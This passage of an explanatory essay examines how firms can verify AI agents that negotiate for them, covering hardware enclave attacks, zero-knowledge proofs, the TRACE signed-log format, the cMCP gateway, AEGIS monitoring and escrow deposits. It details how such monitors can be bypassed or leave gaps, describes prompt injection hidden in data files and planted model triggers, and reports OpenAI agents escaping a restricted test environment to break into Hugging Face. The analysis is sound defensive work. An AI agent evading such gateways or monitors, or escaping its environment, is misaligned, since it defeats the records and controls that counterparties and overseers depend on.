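Requiring a listed processor blocks the easy version of the attack, since a key stolen in the buyer's office belongs to a processor that isn't on the list. But the seller now has to trust the data center's staff and whoever maintains the list, as well as the chip maker. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as two ways an attacker could reach a server in a data center. Whoever maintains the list also has to remove processors as they leave the building. Otherwise someone could buy a retired server, extract its key at home, and sign attestations that appear to come from the data center. Keeping processors in a data center also gives little protection against the Milan attack, because a customer who rents a whole server with remote management access may be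 able to carry out the entire attack remotely. A careful verifier would therefore reject the Milan generation altogether.

Using enclaves from several makers can reduce dependence on any one of them. If the midpoint program runs on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the seller accepts a price only when both attest to it, a cheat has to compromise both. But an owner with physical access to both machines only has to pay for two attacks, and Battering RAM works on both makers' servers. The second machine adds much more protection if a different party hosts it. Keeping a copy of a secret on each machine makes the secret easier to steal, because a thief can choose the weaker machine. Splitting the secret, as NDAI proposes, helps less if one technique works on all the machines.

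Chip makers can also revoke a stolen key by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. This works well when a thief posts the key online, but if a buyer uses it only in private negotiations, the maker can't detect it, because the forged documents are as valid as real ones. Revoking every processor that might be affected isn't realistic either, since Chuang and colleagues believe their results affect nearly all the server enclaves on sale at the time. For Milan, raising the minimum firmware version doesn't stop a thief who can calculate the keys for all versions, so AMD would have to revoke the individual chip.

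The remaining option is to accept the risk and limit what an attacker could win. This is sound as long as the limit covers everything one key can be used for. If getting the key costs C and each forged attestation earns the attacker g, the attacker breaks even after C/g deals. In the midpoint sale, a buyer who reads the seller's ask earns 20 more than by bidding honestly. If prices are in dollars, $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after 50 deals, even with a cap of $100 on each deal. Estimates of C also go out of date, and a firm that relied on the older figure of $170,000 would have set its limit 170 times too high.

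An attestation from the counterparty's own server is still useful for small deals between firms that would lose more from being caught cheating than from trading honestly, because it rules out the easy ways to cheat. It is almost worthless for a deal over an invention worth millions, unless a neutral party hosts the machine.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference avoids the problem, because its validity doesn't depend on hardware. The operator commits to a model by publishing a value c that fixes the weights W without revealing them. For an input x and an answer r, the operator then proves the statement

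"I know weights W such that Commit(W) = c and f(W, x) = r."

The verifier learns that this is true but nothing else about W. The operator can also keep part of the input private, such as the prompt, by committing to it the same way. It makes no difference who owns the computer or what they have attached to its memory.

Someone can check a computation without repeating it or seeing all of it. One example is a classic method for checking matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's computing time. Suppose the operator claims that C = AB for n × n matrices A, B and C. The verifier picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is right, the two always agree. If even one entry of C is wrong, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, they agree with probability at most 1/p. With p near 2^61, that is less than one in a quintillion. For n = 4,096, standard multiplication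 takes about 69 billion steps, while the check takes about 50 million.

In this simple form, the verifier sees the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems add commitments so that the operator can answer random challenges about the weights without showing them. The challenges usually come from a hash of the operator's commitments, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. The systems use lookup tables or approximations for the steps in a language model that are not sums and products. They also round the weights to whole numbers, so the proof covers a rounded version of the model, and an audit score for the original wouldn't automatically apply.

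Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. zkGPT, a system from 2025, proves a run of GPT-2 in just under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has a little over 100 million parameters. *zkPyTorch*, also from 2025, reports about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, a 300-token message would take 12.5 hours. *FlashProve-Next* reports a slowdown of 71 to 93 times. If an ordinary deployment processes the prompt in half a second, the proof would take roughly 35 to 47 seconds, which a firm negotiating a contract could tolerate. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and their providers would have to produce the proofs, since nobody else has the weights.

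Two firms can reduce the computation needed by proving less. The agent could commit to each message as it sends it, and the seller could later pick one message in 20 at random and demand proofs of those. An operator who used the wrong model for 30 messages would go undetected with probability 0.95^30, or 21 percent. This works only if a penalty is still possible after the deal. Alternatively, the operator could prove only the wrapper. The midpoint rule is one comparison, one addition and one division, so proving it takes little computation. The buyer could prove that the price follows from its committed bid and the seller's ask, without anyone proving what a language model did beforehand.

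Like an attestation, a proof that a program ran correctly doesn't restrict which inputs the operator chooses, even if producing the proof took no time or computation. A buyer who enters 70 instead of 100 can prove that the program correctly bid 70, and an operator who runs nine sessions can prove the best result and hide the other eight. The proof also doesn't reveal the private prompt.

The proof also doesn't make the model's behavior more predictable, because it covers one input and one output. Freysa's developers could have proved that their model, given those messages, output the decision to send away the $47,000. A proof also wouldn't reveal a planted trigger, because a model with a trigger still computes its answers correctly from its weights, as a clean model does.

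A proof also can't replace an enclave that is used to keep data secret, because whoever produces the proof has to run the model and therefore sees all its inputs. In NDAI, the buyer's agent has to read the invention. If the agent ran on the buyer's ordinary server, the buyer could read the invention too, and then produce a valid proof that the agent had declined to pay.

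## TRACE: signed records of what an agent did

Hashes, audit scores and zero-knowledge proofs describe a program or a single computation. A firm that lets an agent place orders for months also wants to know what the agent did. Nobody can certify in advance how a language model will respond to every message, but software can log each action, and the other party can check the log for breaches afterwards.

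An ordinary log is weak evidence for a counterparty because the operator, whose conduct is in question, keeps it. Signing the log doesn't help if the operator's own software has the key. One remedy is to have an attested program write and sign the log inside an enclave.

### What a record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft format for such logs. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, introduced it in June 2026 after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On August 25 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE's governance. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller.

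Reports conflict on who hosts the technical work. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* names the Coalition for Secure AI as the host, as did early versions of the Linux Foundation's and OPAQUE's statements. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this, then printed a correction after learning that both statements no longer mentioned the coalition. So the coalition is probably not the host, at least for now.

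The specification's page on the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record. Its fields rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Field | Sample value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | A payments agent in production | The operator's identity system |
| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | A statement by the operator or by Anthropic |
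| **Runtime** | AMD SEV-SNP, with a measurement | The processor's signature |
| **Policy** | A hash of the rules, in "enforce" mode | The attested program |
| **Data class** | "Confidential" | Whoever labeled the data |
| **Tools called** | Three calls, with a hash of the log | The attested program |
| **Build** | The service that compiled the code | That service's statement |
| **Appraisal** | "Affirming" | The verifier that the record names |

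The same PyPI page overstates when it describes each field as independently verifiable. No processor can confirm that data deserve the label "confidential". An operator who uses Claude over the internet has no copy of the weights to hash, so the model field would have to depend on Anthropic's word.

The sample also contains a small mistake in its dates. Its issue time, written as a count of seconds, converts to June 23, 2025, but its public registry entry is dated a year later. A seller who checked the dates would reject this record.

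### Who signs it, and how to check it

The software that produces these records is cMCP, a gateway between an agent and its tools. Agents commonly call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes how the gateway handles those calls:

1. At startup, the gateway hashes its own code, its configuration and the policy, and the hardware includes the result in an attestation.
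2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which compares it with the policy and then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
3. The gateway adds the call and its decision to a log.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs the record with a key that never leaves the enclave.

The attested program is therefore the gateway. The agent and its language model can run anywhere, and neither they nor the operator can sign a record.

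The log is a hash chain. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, the gateway calculates

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

and signs the last value. Changing e₁ changes h₁ and so every value after it, which means that nobody can rewrite an early entry without the signature failing.

A seller who receives a record checks the signature against the attested key, compares the policy's hash with the one both firms approved, and recalculates the chain. The gateway comes with a program that does these checks offline, but the program requires only the record as input. The approved hash is optional, and a seller who leaves it out hasn't checked that the gateway was applying the agreed policy.

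The seller also has to check which mode the gateway ran in. In "advisory" mode the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it lets them through without logging them. Blocking is the default, but the quick-start instructions use advisory mode, so a careless operator could easily leave it on. The gateway can also run without an enclave, in which case the record is signed but not backed by hardware. According to PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, which covers an earlier version, the automatic setting fell back to this software mode if it found no suitable hardware. In that case, the newer version does not start unless the operator explicitly asks for software mode.

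A July 2026 release of MCP lets any server handle any request, so one server may no longer see a whole conversation. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) argues that evidence should therefore accompany each call. The gateway can sign a record per call, but by default it signs one per session. An operator who cuts the power before a session ends could leave the counterparty with no signed record.

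Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a business model in which anyone could produce records for free and companies would charge to vouch for them, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Siddique concedes that this could concentrate trust in a few firms, which an open format is supposed to avoid.

### Actions that leave no entry

A valid record in enforcing mode proves that these calls passed through this gateway under this policy. OPAQUE's chief executive makes a broader claim in OPAQUE (2026), that companies can prove what their models and agents "actually did". Siddique's narrower account is more accurate, because the record covers what reaches the gateway, not what the tool's server does with it. The proof also depends on nobody having used physical access to the machine to steal its signing key.

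OPAQUE cites the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a reason to adopt TRACE. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into the site. But a gateway logs only the calls it receives. If the agents had bypassed the gateway, its record would have been valid but would not have included the attack.

Entries can also go missing from the end of a log. If an operator deletes the third of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, and the seller notices only if it already knows the last hash or the number of calls. An IETF (2026) draft from April, one of many proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, therefore requires an unbroken sequence of records. The operator signs each record, and an independent custodian stores it and returns a receipt. The operator can't later withdraw record 7 without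 leaving a gap between 6 and 8. But if the operator never submits an action, there is no gap, because the next action it submits becomes record 7.

A more reliable way to get a complete record is to make the gateway the only route to something valuable. If the key to the buyer's wallet exists only inside the gateway's enclave, every payment from that wallet must have passed through the gateway. The seller can also compare the record with the payments and orders the seller received. These methods establish a complete record for one wallet or one business relationship, but they don't reveal a second wallet or a phone call to a competitor. Confining the agent so that it can reach the outside world only through the gateway would cover more, but AgenTrust still describes its sandbox for this as experimental.

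A complete record can still fail to show a breach if the policy doesn't express what the parties meant. Suppose two firms agree that the buyer's agent won't show the seller's drawings to competitors, but the written policy only blocks three named companies. If the agent sends the drawings to a fourth competitor, the gateway allows the call, and the record correctly shows that the agent complied with the policy.

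A record also doesn't undo a breach. If the drawings have leaked, a signed entry helps the seller prove it but doesn't get them back.

### Recording the whole conversation

The gateway's log lists the name of each tool, the class of data and the decision, but not what the agents wrote to each other. If a seller's agent promises a two-year warranty in a chat message, neither side can use the log to settle a later dispute about that promise.

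*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a fuller format that includes prompts, replies, tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning where available. The records are meant to let people reconstruct events afterward, and the draft recommends keeping them for at least 12 months. To show that a record matches what happened, the draft relies on evidence about the recording software, as in *RFC 9334*.

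Such detailed records are a problem for negotiators, because the buyer's record might contain its private prompt and reasoning such as "we can go up to 100". The buyer could give the seller only a hash of the record during the negotiation and show the full text to an arbitrator if there is a dispute. The arbitrator should treat the written reasoning with caution, because it is also model output and may not explain why the model acted as it did.

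The draft is still a proposal. Its February version expired on August 29, 2026, under the six-month limit for all such drafts.

### AEGIS: comparing actions with the job

A log read the next day is too late to stop an agent that is copying files now. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that checks an agent's actions against its assigned job every second. They designed it for shared scientific supercomputers, where an agent with a valid login might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a data file and send confidential data to an outsider. The access controls wouldn't block this because the user has permission to read the data.

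Before the job starts, AEGIS gives the agent a profile of what the job requires, listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use, how long it may run, and which other agents it may share data with. A person can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from the job description. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts, and signs a report every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

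The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon after, they may be smuggling data out, even though each looks harmless by itself.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack on a real server, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. Detection took about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval it took five seconds. Before detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes could include a wallet's private key, which is usually 32 bytes long.

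The verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor's time. In a stress test that only read files, the monitor made reading 28 percent slower, though ordinary jobs would slow down much less.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled simulation. A network filter, a file-auditing tool and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, a system that analyzed each agent separately caught none, and AEGIS caught all four. When the researchers switched off any one of AEGIS's four specialized checks, it missed one attack, a different one for each check.

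This match suggests that the attacks and the checks were designed to fit each other, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack. One of the four checks, a search for known injection phrases, is off by default. Without it, AEGIS caught only three attacks in the simulation, although on the real server other rules caught the fourth.

There were no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. By the same formula as for clean audits, the true rate could still be as high as

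1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 7 percent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as the profile, and that it limits the damage from a violation without preventing the first step. The design also assumes that whoever runs the computers is honest and that the attack comes from outside, which is a problem in a negotiation. A buyer could use AEGIS to protect its agent from a seller's injected instructions. But unless a neutral party runs the machines, AEGIS would be much weaker evidence for the seller, because the buyer controls the monitor.

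### InterSAGE: tying a record to a responsible party

Proof of a breach is little use to a seller who can't tell who is responsible for the agent. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card for agents that names the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. Each part has its own signature, so an attacker who takes over the operator's server can't use it to impersonate another developer. Two agents attest to each other before they deal, and each can check the other's card.

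The card also limits what the agent may do, and each later stage can narrow the limit but not widen it. If the developer permits payments up to 1,000 and the operator lowers the limit to 100, no setting in the running agent can raise it to 200. This protects against a mistake in a later configuration, but it doesn't show that 100 was a sensible limit.

InterSAGE records every action in a hash chain, which the agent signs with a key that the operating system's kernel protects. An operator normally controls its own kernel, so a suspicious counterparty would want the kernel to run inside an enclave too. Zou and colleagues call it a positioning paper and leave proofs and performance tests to later publications, so nobody can yet tell how well the design works.

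### Escrow and deposits

Evidence matters more when it has consequences. The strongest arrangement makes the breach impossible. If the buyer in the midpoint sale puts the price of 80 into escrow before the seller ships the item, the buyer can't keep the item and refuse to pay. A program can act as the escrow agent if it can observe the condition for releasing the money, such as a delivery company's signature.

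A deposit can deter breaches that the program can detect but not prevent. Suppose a firm gains g by cheating, the other side detects this with probability p, and the firm then loses a deposit D. On average, cheating earns g − pD, so it doesn't pay if

pD ≥ g, or D ≥ g/p.

For a gain of 40 and an 80 percent chance of detection, the deposit has to be at least 50. If the chance of detection is only 5 percent, the deposit has to be at least 800, which is ten times the price of the item. Better records make deposits affordable because they increase the chance of detection.

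The formula assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the victim can recover it, for instance because the money is still in escrow, cheating earns 40 only in the 20 percent of cases that go undetected. The average gain is then 8, and a deposit of 10 is enough.

False alarms make deposits costly for honest firms too. If 7 percent of honest deals triggered an alarm, a firm with a deposit of 50 would lose 3.50 per deal on average, out of a gain of 20. A seller who receives the buyer's forfeited deposit also has a reason to fake or provoke a breach, so it may be safer to send the money to a third party.

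Deposits don't help with breaches that no program can detect, so firms still rely on contracts and reputation for those. A court can inspect the goods, hear witnesses, decide what a vague term meant and order a refund. But a lawsuit is slow, and it costs too much for a deal worth 80. Reputation is cheaper, but it works only on firms that expect to keep trading under the same name.

### A supply deal, term by term

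In *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new British research center, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a component supplier. A supplier's agent with no previous relationship to the manufacturer claims that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable.

Suppose the two agents agree on 1,000 steel brackets for $10,000, to be made from the manufacturer's confidential drawings. The terms of the deal divide into three groups:

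| Term | What code can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's agent pays no more than $10,000 | Enforce it | The wallet contains only that amount |
| The supplier gets paid once the carrier confirms delivery | Enforce it | An escrow program can check the carrier's signature |
| The supplier's agent uses only approved tools | Enforce it at the gateway | The gateway blocks other calls that reach it |
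| The supplier ships by March 1 | Record it | A program can read the carrier's timestamp but can't load the truck |
| The supplier reports any delay within a day | Record it | A message has a time, but code can't make staff admit a problem |
| The brackets bear the specified load | Nothing | The program receives a delivery note, not a bracket |
| The supplier's staff keep the drawings secret | Nothing | People can photograph a screen |
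| The steel has a low carbon footprint | Nothing | The program sees only the supplier's claim |

A deposit lets a program enforce terms that code alone can only record. For example, the program could deduct $100 from the supplier's deposit for each day after March 1. It would deduct the money even if a flood had closed the road, unless somebody had written an exception for floods.

The supplier could meet every term that code can enforce or record and still deliver 1,000 useless brackets on time. The escrow program would then release the payment, because the carrier had signed for the boxes. The manufacturer could instead require its own inspector's approval before payment, but then it could reject good brackets to get a discount. Using an independent inspector avoids this but requires trusting another party.

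CCTI wants to make more of the physical facts checkable. It announced its launch on November 9, 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British government research agency. Human auditors now check claims about such facts, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers. CCTI plans to bind data to their source, then combine them in proofs that don't reveal the data.

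A supplier's electricity meter, for example, could sign its readings. The supplier could then prove that its power use per bracket was below an agreed limit without revealing how much power it used or how many brackets it made. But the meter, like the gateway, records only what passes through it. If the factory also ran an unmetered diesel generator, the proof would still be valid, but the conclusion about the factory's emissions would be wrong.

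Quality is harder to prove. A testing machine could sign strength measurements for 20 brackets, but the supplier would choose the best 20, just as an operator can show the best of nine runs. The manufacturer can prevent this by picking serial numbers at random after the supplier has finished the batch. If a tenth of the brackets are weak, the chance that 20 random picks all miss the weak ones is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Somebody still has to confirm that each bracket tested is the one that was picked.

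CCTI's central hypothesis is that agents with such proofs will reach agreements they otherwise couldn't. For a $10,000 order of brackets, sending an inspector may still be cheaper.
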